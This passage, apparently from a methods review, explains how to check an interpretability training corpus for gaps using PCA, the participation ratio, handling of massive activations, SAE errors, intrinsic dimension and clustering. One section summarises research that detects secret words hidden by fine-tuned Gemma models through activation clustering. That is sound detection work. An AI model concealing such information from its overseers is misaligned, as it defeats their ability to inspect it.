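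For example, suppose the activations vary along three directions, and the total variance is 10 in both corpora:

| Direction | Variance in the reference | Variance in the corpus | Corpus variance / reference variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| C | 4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The top two components of the corpus, A and B, account for 99 percent of its own variance but leave out 40 percent of the reference variance. The top two components of a good random sample of the reference are A and C, which leave out only 10 percent. The corpus components leave out 30 percentage points more because the corpus has almost no variation along C.

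*Globally aligned Principal Component Analysis for multi-group data* (2026) similarly calculates how much of each group's variance a shared set of components explains. It also measures the angles between sets of components, using the average squared cosine, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example, the sets {A, B} and {A, C} score 0.5. This score ignores variance, so a mismatch in a low-variance direction counts as much as one in a high-variance direction. The leftover share is more useful for a coverage check because it weights directions by the reference variance.

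But the leftover share depends on k. With all three components, it is zero for both corpora, even though the activation corpus barely varies along C. Researchers should calculate it for several values of k and also compare the two corpora's variances in each direction, as in the last column of the table. The principal components of the reference are the natural directions to start with. In the baseline sample, the variance ratios scatter around 1, and a ratio far below that scatter suggests a gap.

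The direction with the largest shortfall may lie between the reference's components. Methods from contrastive PCA can search for it. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) compares a target dataset with a background dataset and looks for directions with high target variance and low background variance. If the target is the reference corpus and the background is the activation corpus, these directions are possible gaps. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) finds them by solving

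C_target v = λ [(1 − β) I + β C_background] v

where I is the identity matrix and β a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. At β = 1, λ is simply the target variance divided by the background variance, the inverse of the ratio in the table.

That plain ratio can single out a direction with almost no variance. Suppose a fourth direction, D, has a variance of 0.0001 in the reference and 0.000001 in the corpus. Its ratio is 100, compared with 40 for C, so D ranks as the worst gap. Setting β = 0.5 reverses the order, with C scoring 7.3 and D scoring 0.0002. Giving low-variance directions less weight is usually sensible, although they can still carry important information.

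A search over thousands of dimensions will also find some extreme ratios by chance. To see how extreme these can be, researchers can run the same search with the baseline sample in place of the activation corpus. They should then measure any direction they find on reference documents held out of the search.

To learn what a missing direction represents, someone has to read the reference texts whose activations lie farthest along it at either end. The direction may not represent a single subject. Dey and colleagues tested PCA on artificial image filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase. It recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, perhaps because principal components must be perpendicular. They also warn of confirmation bias, since people more readily see the attributes they expect.

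Both comparisons subtract each corpus's own mean, so they miss cases where the two clouds have the same shape but different centres. Researchers should also compare the distance between the two means with the distance for the baseline sample. They also need clustering to find empty regions within directions both corpora share.

### How sample size changes the figures

PCA on n points can find at most n − 1 directions, so a small sample makes its source look less varied than it is. Stolte and Fetzer found that 34 components held 90 percent of the variance for 51 dialogues from the full version of their generator, but 401 dialogues from the same generator required 139 components. The participation ratio rose from 23.3 to 41.5.

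For the participation ratio, there is a fairly simple explanation. Its denominator, Σλⱼ², is roughly the average of (xᵢ · xⱼ)² over all pairs of centred activations, including the pairing of each activation with itself. If every activation has about the same length, each self-pairing contributes about T², where T is the total variance. One pairing in n is of this kind, so together they add about T²/n. Dividing by T² gives

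1 / measured ratio ≈ 1 / true ratio + 1/n

Chun and colleagues derive a general formula whose third term corrects for recording only some of the neurons. The term is unnecessary for a language model, because researchers can record every coordinate. In a test on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, correcting only for the limited number of sentences worked as well as correcting for limited numbers of both sentences and coordinates.

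The formula raises the generated dialogues' ratios from 23.3 to about 43 and from 41.5 to about 46, so most of the apparent growth came from the sample size. The early version's ratio rises only from 9.2 to about 11, so the full version has nearly four times as many effective directions as the early one, rather than two and a half times as many. Small samples had hidden part of this difference because the bias is largest for the most varied data.

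The formula is approximate. Stolte and Fetzer also measured MedDialog, a collection of real exchanges between doctors and patients, and found ratios of 24.3 at 51 dialogues and 53.0 at 401. The formula corrects these to about 46 and 61, which still differ. Chun and colleagues offer a more exact method that leaves out the self-pairings and makes much weaker assumptions about the data. They have published the code.

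The effective rank has no equally simple correction. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) shows that two sets of eigenvalues with the same effective rank can have different biases, so no single formula can correct them all. The number of components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance is also hard to correct. For these measures, it's best to repeatedly draw samples of equal size and compare those. Stolte and Fetzer drew 200 samples of 51 dialogues from the full 401 and got participation ratios from 20.3 to 26.3, well above the early version's 9.2.

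Samples should be drawn without replacement. Drawing n items from n with replacement leaves only about 63 percent of the distinct items, which lowers the measured rank, as *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) notes. Samples should also match in number of documents, not just number of activations.

Averaging activations over a whole text also requires matching the lengths of the texts. When Stolte and Fetzer shortened their dialogues from about 71 sentences to 8, the participation ratio measured on 401 dialogues rose from 41.5 to 59.3. Their corpus scored below MedDialog before the change and above it afterwards.

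With enough data, the figures hardly vary between samples. Wang and colleagues took five separate samples of 10 million tokens and measured the outputs of one attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank averaged 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A sample of 10 million tokens is therefore enough to estimate the effective rank for the source it was drawn from, but not to find what that source is missing.

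### Directions that looked like noise

A study of CLIP models suggests how a gap can appear in practice. These models turn images and captions into vectors in the same space, so that a picture lies close to its description. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, looked for directions in this space that carry no meaning. They calculated one covariance matrix for images and one for captions, scaled each to a total variance of 1, and averaged the two. The images were ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and about 250,000 from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. They also used a million LAION captions.

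Researchers classed directions with very small eigenvalues as noise. In the CLIP model they studied most closely, these made up 164 of 768 directions. With them removed, the correct ImageNet category was among the model's top five predictions 91.1 percent of the time, down only slightly from 91.2 percent. Removing 164 randomly chosen directions lowered the figure to 89.3 percent.

Grzywaczewski and colleagues then looked at the LAION images with the strongest values in the noise directions. When they calculated the image covariance from LAION alone, most of these images were placeholders for pictures no longer available. When they calculated it from ImageNet alone, many of the images came from Marvel films, but none of the top examples with the LAION covariance did.

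A likely reason is that ImageNet predates these films. Activations on ImageNet photographs would vary little along the directions that help represent the films, so these directions would look like noise even though the model uses them for other images. In a coverage check's terms, ImageNet is the activation corpus, LAION is the reference, and these directions have a low ratio of corpus variance to reference variance. A test of ImageNet accuracy would probably not reveal the gap, because the test photographs also lack these films.

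The low-variance directions of individual ImageNet categories also overlapped by more than 90 percent with the model's overall noise directions, but the categories all come from one dataset and could all lack the same content. Grzywaczewski and colleagues offer ImageNet's age only as a possible explanation, and the finding rests on a small visual inspection. They didn't measure how much Marvel images vary along these directions, or add such images to ImageNet to see whether the directions stopped looking like noise.

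## How explained variance misleads

A few unusual tokens can account for almost all the variance in a set of activations, and information that a simple classifier can extract with over 90 percent accuracy may account for hardly any. Explained variance is therefore evidence about coverage only after several checks. Some fixes for these problems also discard information that a tool may need.

### Massive activations

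In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations depend little on the text's content. Early layers produce them, and later layers use them to create attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the text contains.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much they affect PCA. They recorded about 65,700 activations from 88 Wikipedia articles at each layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model whose layers they number from 0 to 11:

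| Activations | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings, before any layer | 5% |
| Layer 1 | 21% |
| Layer 2 | 59% |
| Layers 3 to 6 | 92–93% |
| Layer 9 | 78% |
| Layer 11 | 64% |
| After the final normalisation | 6% |

In three copies of the model with random, untrained weights, the share was about 4 to 5 percent at nearly every layer. The concentration therefore comes from training, not from the texts or the architecture alone.

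If one component holds a share p₁ of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/p₁². At 93 percent the ceiling is 1.16, however varied the texts are. For example, eigenvalues of 90, 5, 3 and 2 give a participation ratio of

100² / (90² + 5² + 3² + 2²) = 1.23

Without the first eigenvalue, the ratio is 10² / (5² + 3² + 2²) = 2.63. The large component also makes gaps harder to detect. A corpus with no variation along the fourth direction would leave only 2 percent of the variance unexplained with the first component included, but 20 percent without it.

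Two signs help to identify the problem. The first component may measure almost nothing except the length of the activation. In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between the two was above 0.999. The component's share of the variance also falls as texts get longer, because a smaller fraction of the tokens then have massive activations. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the share was 88 percent for extracts of 128 tokens, 67 percent for 512 tokens and 33 percent for 2,049 tokens. A corpus of short extracts can therefore look much more concentrated than a reference corpus of long transcripts, even if both cover the same subjects.

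The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token of each text. Delisle and Tan tested this on several models, using extracts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | First component, all tokens | First component, without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with a start marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without a start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
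| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

This discards very little data, but it works only if the massive activations are confined to the first token. The two Llama results show that where they occur can depend on a minor setting, such as whether the software adds a marker at the start of each text.

Filtering by length removes massive activations wherever they occur. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan excluded activations more than five times as long as the median, which removed 0.8 percent of them and lowered the first component's share of the variance from 99.7 to 2.9 percent. The result depends on the cut-off. At layer 30, a limit of ten times the median lowered the share from 75 to 8 percent, but a limit of twenty times the median removed nothing. Limits based on the standard deviation, like the one Wang and colleagues used, are riskier because extreme activations inflate the standard deviation.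 If all ordinary activations had one length and all extreme ones another, a limit of five standard deviations would miss the extreme ones whenever they made up more than 1 in 26 activations.

Filtering out extreme activations is suitable for measuring spread, but not for building the training corpus, where it can leave a severe gap. When Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for GPT-2 without the small group of tokens that have extreme activations, it did about as well as a standard SAE on ordinary tokens. But on all tokens together, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, compared with 0.4 percent for the standard SAE.

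Normalising activations keeps every token but discards differences in vector length, so it is less suitable for an SAE trained on unscaled activations. In Pythia-160M, the final normalisation reduces the first principal component's share of the variance from 64 to 6 percent.

Researchers can also subtract the first component from every activation, which keeps all the tokens but loses any information along that direction. The loss seems negligible for ordinary subject matter. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions from the activations of eight models. Removing the first component changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. With the first component alone, the classifiers reached 38 to 40 percent, compared with 79 to 86 percent for the whole activation.

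The model's predictions do depend on this component. When Delisle and Tan replaced it with its average value inside Qwen-2.5-7B, prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Researchers should therefore remove it only from the activations they analyse, not from the running model.

For most coverage checks, subtracting the component is the best of these remedies because it keeps every token and most differences in length. Researchers should find the direction in the reference corpus and remove it from both corpora, because the first components of the two corpora may differ slightly in direction. They should also check that no second outlier remains. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the second component held about 9 percent of the variance left after removing the first, so one removal was enough. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component held only 11 percent of the total variance, so removing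 it might discard ordinary variation for little benefit.

Massive activations also inflate the usual score for an SAE, the share of variance that it reproduces. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96 percent of the variance, but the first component held 99.89 percent of it and was easy to reproduce. If the error along that component is negligible,

unexplained share outside the first component ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − p₁)

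which gives 0.00037 / 0.00112, or 33 percent. A team that compared two SAEs by the total score could therefore overlook a large improvement from better training texts.

### Important information with little variance

The variance along a direction doesn't show how useful that direction is to the model or to someone studying it. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) provide an example in *Fresh in Memory*. They replaced each name in facts about 16,000 famous people with a made-up alias and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another and recorded its activations on new questions, such as what an alias means.

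A linear classifier distinguished aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for aliases it wasn't trained on. When the researchers mixed all the groups from the start, classifiers did no better than chance. The activations therefore contained information about when the model had learned about each person.

The researchers averaged the activations for each of six groups and fitted a plane to the averages. The plane explained only 1.13 percent of the variance of the individual activations. They also ran PCA on the activations of a second model, which they had fine-tuned in two stages. The top components explained less than 10 percent of the variance and didn't separate the stages.

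A classifier can be accurate on a direction with little variance because its accuracy depends on the gap between two groups relative to the spread within each group. Suppose a direction has a variance of 1 out of a total of 1,000, with 0.9 coming from the gap between two equally large groups and 0.1 from differences within them. Each group's average is then three within-group standard deviations from the midpoint. If each group is normally distributed, a classifier would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Yet a researcher who kept only enough components to explain 99 percent of the variance could discard this direction.

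Suppose a team wants a tool to find facts that someone recently inserted into a model by fine-tuning. A corpus without any such facts might still match the reference closely on explained variance. In experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the two-stage model could name the right training stage for about 80 percent of new aliases after some extra fine-tuning, so this information is accessible to the models. The experiments used small models and artificial data, and the researchers don't claim that models normally use the information.

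Directions can also account for much of the length of activations but have little direct effect on which token the model predicts next. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes a group of such directions, though some features in the group affect how confident the prediction is. The paper also reports features that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. If a corpus varies too little along one of these, its texts may be too short, even if their subjects are varied enough.

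To check for low-variance signals, researchers can list the distinctions that matter for the tool, then collect labelled reference texts and train a linear classifier for each. They then compare how the two corpora are distributed along each classifier's direction, measured in standard deviations of the reference. This check only finds signals on the list.

Whitening, a more general remedy, divides each principal component by its standard deviation so that all directions count equally, but it amplifies noise along with any weak signals. When Delisle and Tan whitened Qwen-2.5-7B activations before training an SAE, the error outside the first component fell by 39 percent, but the total error rose by a factor of 2.4.

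### What SAEs fail to reconstruct

SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained, which is called the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied these errors in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used about 247,000 activations from the Pile and, like O'Neill and colleagues later, tried to predict each error with a linear map. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. A similar map predicted the size of each error much better.

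Engels and colleagues then separated the part of the error that the map could predict from the part it couldn't. At the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same number of active features had a smaller total error, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one trained on the unpredictable part had a higher reconstruction error and learned less interpretable features.

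When Engels and colleagues replaced activations inside the model with SAE reconstructions, both the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error worsened the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to their size. They hypothesize that wider SAEs gradually learn the missing features that make up the predictable part, while the unpredictable part has a structure that a sum of a few directions describes poorly. They varied the width of the SAEs but not the training texts, so their results can't show whether better coverage would reduce either part.

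Researchers who measure coverage with SAE features, as Li and colleagues do, can partly compensate for these errors by measuring them separately on each kind of reference text. A small SAE may be enough for this, because Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs have high error on mostly the same tokens.

### Directions that only some texts use

PCA on a whole corpus favours directions along which many texts vary. Directions that only a few texts depend on may rank low or fall below the cut-off.

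*Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, by the pseudonymous blogger tailcalled (2024), describes the most direct test of this idea, an informal experiment on Llama-3 8B. The model completed the phrase "I believe the meaning of life is", and tailcalled collected its vectors from all layers and tokens. Tailcalled found the main directions of these vectors using singular value decomposition, which here amounts to PCA without subtracting the mean. Tailcalled then let each layer add to the residual stream only along the top n of the 4,096 directions, and looked for the smallest n at which the original text was still as likely as in the unmodified model.

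The answer was 1,886, so the experiment removed more than half of the directions from every layer's contribution without making this text less likely. However, when the restricted model wrote new text from the same prompt, the text was still about happiness but its grammar was broken. With no prompt, the restricted model again wrote about being happy, whereas the unmodified model usually produced a maths question.

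When the blogger tailcalled compared four texts, each pair of subspaces overlapped about as much as random subspaces of the same sizes would. By this measure, two random subspaces with 1,886 of 4,096 directions each have an overlap of about 1,886² / 4,096, or 868. But in a larger run with 1,291 generated texts, mostly maths, at least about half of the texts used even the least-used direction. Tailcalled took this as evidence that the model has no directions reserved for particular subjects, which weakens the claim in the post's title.

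The experiment took a few days, and tailcalled calls the outcome "kind of a null result". The size of a text's subspace may also partly reflect its length. The completed text has roughly 70 tokens, which give about 2,300 vectors over 32 layers, and these can span at most that many directions. The experiment suggests that researchers should look at texts separately, but it doesn't show how many directions a text needs.

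Delisle and Tan provide firmer evidence that different activations require different directions to describe them. After removing the first principal component, they reconstructed activations from Llama-3.1-8B using 64 numbers per token. A fixed set of 64 principal components left 69 percent of the remaining variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token left 59 percent, and an SAE, which chooses 64 features from a dictionary of 16,384, left 25 percent. A small fixed set of directions therefore describes these activations poorly, but a few well-chosen features from a large dictionary can approximate each one fairly well.

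A coverage check can avoid this problem by comparing the corpora separately for each source. Suppose a reference corpus is 2 percent code and 98 percent web text, and both have the same mean and total variance. Half of the code's variance could lie along directions that the activation corpus lacks and the web text doesn't use, yet those directions would account for only 1 percent of the variance in the whole reference corpus. Comparing by source requires enough documents from each source for a stable estimate, and it can't reveal differences within a source unless researchers divide that source further.

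### Curved structure

PCA describes activations with straight directions, so it can't show whether the activations lie on a curve. A coiled spring extends in three dimensions, but one number specifies a position along the wire. Intrinsic dimension measures how many such numbers a dataset needs locally, which is one for the spring.

Researchers can estimate it from distances between neighbouring points. A method called TwoNN finds the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points lie on a surface of dimension d and are spread evenly enough over short distances, then

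share of points with r₂ / r₁ greater than t = t^(−d)

The higher the dimension, the more often the two distances are almost equal.

In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) compared TwoNN with three other methods of estimating intrinsic dimension. They chose one that tracks how points join into groups as the distance allowed between them grows. They treated the token vectors from each text as a separate cloud of points and found that most well-formed texts had an intrinsic dimension between 5 and 15.

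They concluded that the vectors have a local dimension of about 10 but occupy about 60 linear dimensions, which would mean that the surface is strongly curved. They estimated the second figure indirectly, by calculating how well the top k principal components explained the variance of each text and finding that this correlated most strongly with intrinsic dimension at about k = 60.

The intrinsic dimension also differed by genre, averaging about 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical texts, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, opinion and fiction. Scientific texts repeat more of their vocabulary, which tends to lower their intrinsic dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that nonlinear measures of dimension, unlike linear ones such as PCA, capture how meanings combine in language.

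A coverage check can compare the average intrinsic dimension of the two corpora, source by source. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts shorter than 150 tokens because the estimates were unstable, so the comparison doesn't work for a corpus of very short extracts. A difference suggests the corpora contain different kinds of text, but it doesn't show what is missing. Two corpora can have the same intrinsic dimension and still lie in different parts of the space.

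Single concepts can also have curved representations. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, such as the days of the week arranged in order around a ring. PCA can find the plane that contains the ring, but it can't show whether the corpus covers the whole ring.

Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, and the activation corpus contains only January, April, July and October. The full set of months and the corpus both have a mean at the centre and a variance of 0.5 in each direction. The participation ratio, leftover share and distance between the means therefore show no difference, although two-thirds of the months are missing. To find the missing months, researchers have to count the activations near each position on the circle.

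### What a PCA result can still support

If the corpus still varies far less than the reference along some direction after researchers have dealt with massive activations, the difference is good evidence of a gap in coverage, provided it also passes the earlier tests against random samples and held-out documents.

A close match supports only the claim that, at the layer and scaling tested, the corpus varies about as much as the reference along the highest-variance directions, both overall and within each source. If the classifier outputs also have similar distributions, the claim extends to the low-variance signals the team chose to test. Some regions may still contain no examples, as the missing months illustrate. The match also doesn't show that the model uses these directions, because principal components are statistics of the activations and not necessarily variables in the model's computation.

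A team can still use PCA to reject a corpus with too little variation before spending money on training. To make the result reproducible, the team should publish the layer, the scaling, the text lengths and the explained variance before and after removing any component, with separate results for each source.

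## Finding thin and empty regions with clusters

Counting the activations near each month can reveal that eight of the twelve months are missing from a ring, which PCA can't show. Clustering makes such a count possible in thousands of dimensions.

### The procedure

1. Record both corpora in the same way and deal with massive activations. Subtract the reference mean from every activation in both corpora, then apply the same scaling to both.
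2. Split the reference documents at random into two halves, and fit cluster centres to the activations of one half.
3. Assign the activation corpus and the other half of the reference to the nearest of these centres, without moving the centres.
4. For each cluster, calculate the occupancy ratio given below.
5. List the clusters with low ratios, starting with those that hold most of the reference, and read a random selection of the reference texts in each.

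occupancy ratio = (share of the activation corpus in the cluster) / (share of the reference in the cluster)

A cluster with 2 percent of the reference and 0.1 percent of the activation corpus has a ratio of 0.05, so it is thin. A ratio of 0 means the cluster is empty, and a ratio well above 1 means the corpus has more of this material than necessary. Splitting the reference prevents some false gaps, because a cluster produced by one odd document will hold almost nothing from the other half.

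To get one figure for the whole corpus, a team can add up the smaller of the two shares in each cluster. The sum is 1 if the corpora have identical shares and 0 if they have no cluster in common.

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a similar comparison to look for secrets in 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each fine-tuned to hide its own secret word, as in the secret-word test of activation oracles. Rumbelow clustered activations from 500 conversations for each version, ran the original model on the same conversations, and listed the clusters that contained activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the original. Rumbelow interpreted each cluster by finding the vocabulary tokens whose vectors were closest in direction to the cluster's mean.

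In 17 of the 21 models, at least one listed cluster had the secret word among its four closest tokens. Two more had clusters with related words, such as "novels" for "book". Empty clusters can therefore point to a meaningful difference, but it was harder to tell which ones mattered. Rumbelow already knew the secret word when picking the best cluster from each list. A rule that selected only the two clusters with the largest excess of fine-tuned activations found the word in 13 models. The cluster for "clock" had 295 activations and the one for "cloud" only 5, so a coverage check shouldn't ignore small clusters.

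### Which corpus to fit the clusters to

If you fit k-means to the activation corpus alone, no cluster will be empty, because each centre is the average of the corpus activations assigned to it. If a cluster loses all its members during fitting, the software usually moves its centre to another activation in the corpus.

Suppose the reference consists of 20 equally large domains, and the activation corpus has equal amounts of 19 of them and none of the twentieth. Suppose also that k-means separates the domains perfectly:

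| Clusters fitted to | Cluster | Share of corpus | Share of reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation corpus | 18 of the 19 clusters | 5.3% each | 5% each | 1.05 |
| Activation corpus | Cluster nearest the missing domain | 5.3% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Reference | 19 of the 20 clusters | 5.3% each | 5% each | 1.05 |
| Reference | Missing domain | 0% | 5% | 0 |

When clusters are fitted to the corpus, each activation from the missing domain is assigned to the nearest centre, even if that centre is far away. In the table, these activations all go to one cluster, which then looks mildly under-represented. If they were spread over several clusters, the under-representation would be hard to notice.

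The distance to the nearest centre can still reveal the problem. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in a related clustering method, an activation from a region missing in training is assigned to the nearest cluster, which reconstructs it poorly. In an informal test with clusters built from the Pile, activations from Bulgarian Wikipedia, which the Pile under-represents, lay farther from the nearest centre than those from ordinary Pile text, and activations from random tokens lay farther still. A team that already has clusters for its activation corpus can therefore look for reference activations unusually far from their nearest centre before fitting anything new.

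Researchers can also fit the centres to both corpora together. This reveals clusters that contain only activations from the activation corpus, which may come from texts the tool doesn't need. They should use equal numbers of activations from each corpus, because k-means places most of its centres where most of the data are. If the activation corpus supplied 99 percent of the data, a domain found only in the reference corpus might not get a centre.

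### What a cluster-size limit catches

A cluster-size limit caps the share of the activation corpus that any one cluster may hold. There appears to be no published standard for this limit, so the 10 percent used here is only an example.

The rule identifies clusters that contain too many activations. For example, if 40 percent of a corpus is near-identical customer service chats, most of their activations may fall in a few clusters that exceed the limit. The team can then remove some of the chats or sample them less often during training.

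But the rule doesn't catch gaps. In the example with 20 domains, the corpus is missing a twentieth of the reference but easily passes, because the largest cluster holds 5.3 percent of the corpus. A corpus with equal amounts of only ten domains would be missing half of the reference and would still pass, because each cluster would hold exactly 10 percent.

A suitable limit also depends on the number of clusters. With five clusters, at least one must hold 20 percent or more of the corpus, so every corpus fails. With 2,000 clusters, the average share is 0.05 percent, and the customer service chats could be spread over 100 clusters without any cluster coming near the limit. Setting a limit on the occupancy ratio instead avoids part of this problem. For example, a team could investigate every cluster whose share of the corpus is more than five times its share of the reference, though this figure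 is also illustrative.

The clustering algorithm itself can produce an oversized cluster. Rumbelow tried adding activations one at a time to clusters whose centres moved with each addition. This often produced clusters that absorbed most of the data as their centres approached the overall mean. If a cluster far exceeds the limit in both corpora, researchers should check the clustering before they remove any texts.

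### Telling a gap from chance

Even a fair sample of the reference can leave some clusters empty. Suppose a cluster holds a share p = 0.1 percent of the reference, and the activation corpus has one activation from each of n independent documents. The chance that a fair sample misses the cluster is (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula used earlier to set the size of the reference. This is about 61 percent for 500 documents and 0.7 percent for 5,000. An empty cluster is therefore little evidence of a gap in the smaller corpus, but fairly good evidence in the larger one if the team chose that cluster beforehand. Usually the team searches every cluster, and with 1,000 clusters of this size, a fair sample of 5,000 documents would leave about seven empty. The expected number falls below one only at about 7,000 documents.

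For thin clusters, the ratio alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is. In a fair sample of 5,000 documents, the same cluster should hold about five activations, and in a fair sample of 20,000 it should hold about 20. Finding one activation in the smaller sample or four in the larger gives the same ratio, 0.2. But the chance of finding one or none in the smaller sample is about 4 percent, while the chance of finding four or fewer in the larger is about 0.002 percent.

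The formula should use the number of documents, not tokens, because activations from one document tend to fall in the same clusters. If each of the 500 documents had 1,000 tokens but its activations all fell in one cluster, the chance of an empty cluster would still be 61 percent.

In practice, most documents are spread over several clusters. If documents are of similar length, a better estimate is

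chance of an empty cluster = (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the share of reference documents with at least one activation in the cluster. Two clusters can each hold 0.1 percent of the activations and have very different values of q. One for a common phrase might include a few tokens from 20 percent of all documents, so it would practically never be empty in a sample of 500. Another might contain half of the tokens from every document on tax law and none from any other. Its q is 0.2 percent, and its chance of being empty is 37 percent. The documents must also be independent of one another: 50 pages generated from one template are closer to one document than to 50.

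The most reliable baseline is again a random sample of the reference. Researchers draw as many whole documents as the activation corpus has from the half of the reference they didn't use for fitting, then calculate each cluster's occupancy ratio. If the reference is too small, they can compare smaller samples of equal size from both corpora. They repeat this a few hundred times to see how low each cluster's ratio falls by chance. With 1,000 clusters, about ten will have ratios in the lowest 1 percent of their own chance range even in a fair sample, so researchers need clearly more than ten flagged clusters as evidence of a gap.

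### Choosing a distance

Standard k-means uses straight-line distance, which depends on both the length and the direction of activations, while cosine distance depends only on direction. For example, the vectors (10, 0) and (1, 0) are nine units apart, but their cosine distance is zero. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only about 1.4 units apart, but their cosine distance is 1 because they are at right angles.

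Rumbelow chose cosine distance because much interpretability research assumes that a model represents features as directions. It only works well after subtracting a common centre. Activations in the residual stream share a large offset from zero, so without this step they all point in roughly the same direction. Researchers can then divide each activation by its length and run standard k-means. For two vectors of length one,

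(straight-line distance)² = 2 − 2 × cosine of the angle between them

so k-means then groups the activations mainly by angle.

The right distance measure depends on the tool, as does the right scaling before PCA. Cosine distance suits activation oracles, but it ignores vector length, so it can't show that an SAE's corpus lacks long vectors. Rumbelow left a comparison of distance measures to future work, and there is little evidence on how much the choice changes the result.

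### Flat, hierarchical and mixture methods

K-means is a flat method, meaning it produces one set of clusters with none nested inside others. Agglomerative clustering is hierarchical. It starts with every activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters.

In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) compared agglomerative clustering with k-means on word vectors from BERT, an older language model, which they had fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Agglomerative clustering compares every pair of vectors, so 245,000 vectors need a table of 60 billion distances. Even with 500 gigabytes of memory, the researchers could cluster only about 250,000 vectors this way, while k-means handled the full dataset.

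K-means also did better when both methods had equal data. With 600 clusters each, 60 percent of the k-means clusters consisted almost entirely of words with the same part of speech, compared with 48 percent of the agglomerative clusters. Agglomerative clustering produced more small clusters, which is a disadvantage for a coverage check because small clusters have the noisiest ratios.

Running k-means repeatedly also produces a hierarchy, with less compute. One informal project on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fitted 64 clusters to a million activations, then kept splitting each cluster in two until there were 2,048. It then assigned about 25 million activations from 50,000 documents to these clusters. A cluster of nouns split into objects, spaces, concepts and groups of people, but when a cluster of verbs split, "is" and "was" appeared on both sides. A hierarchy helps locate gaps in coverage, because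 the noun cluster could have an occupancy ratio of 1 overall while one of its four parts was empty.

In exemplar partitioning, Rumbelow's method, the user sets a distance instead of a number of clusters. The method goes through the activations once. If an activation is within the set distance of an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar, which never moves. This suits the search for rare material because an isolated activation gets its own region, whereas k-means might assign it to a large, distant cluster.

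The method stops when a batch of activations produces no new region. In Rumbelow's main runs, each batch had 16,384 activations from only 128 text extracts. If a kind of text makes up one in 1,000 independent extracts, a batch has an 88 percent chance of containing none of it. Rumbelow notes that the method may stop even though later texts would add regions.

A mixture of factor analysers gives each cluster a shape as well as a centre. Shafran and colleagues model an activation x in cluster k as

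x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which the cluster is stretched, z gives the position along them, and ε is noise. For each activation, the model calculates a probability for every cluster, based on the cluster's shape and overall size. A cluster's share of a corpus is then its average probability over the corpus's activations.

With equal numbers of clusters, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixtures. The shapes also help with a coverage check because they allow a comparison inside each cluster. If the reference spans a whole cluster and the activation corpus occupies only one end, the cluster's share can look normal, but the values of z will differ. Mixtures take more work to train, and Shafran and colleagues started theirs from k-means centres, so k-means is a sensible first step.

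### How many clusters to use

Published numbers vary by a factor of more than 100:

| Source | Method | Clusters | Activations used | Average per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawasly and colleagues | K-means and agglomerative, equal data | 600 | 222,000–245,000 | 370–410 |
| Rumbelow, Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Exemplar partitioning | 203–20,295 | 0.34–15.1 million | 740–1,700 |
| Shafran and colleagues | Mixtures of factor analysers | 1,000–32,000 | 100 million | 3,100–100,000 |

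Two common rules for choosing the number of clusters are the elbow method and the silhouette score. The elbow method uses the number beyond which adding clusters reduces the error only slightly. The silhouette score measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Hawasly and colleagues report that Dalvi and others found neither rule consistent on BERT vectors. Hawasly and colleagues used 600 clusters because Dalvi and others had found 600 to 1,000 satisfactory.

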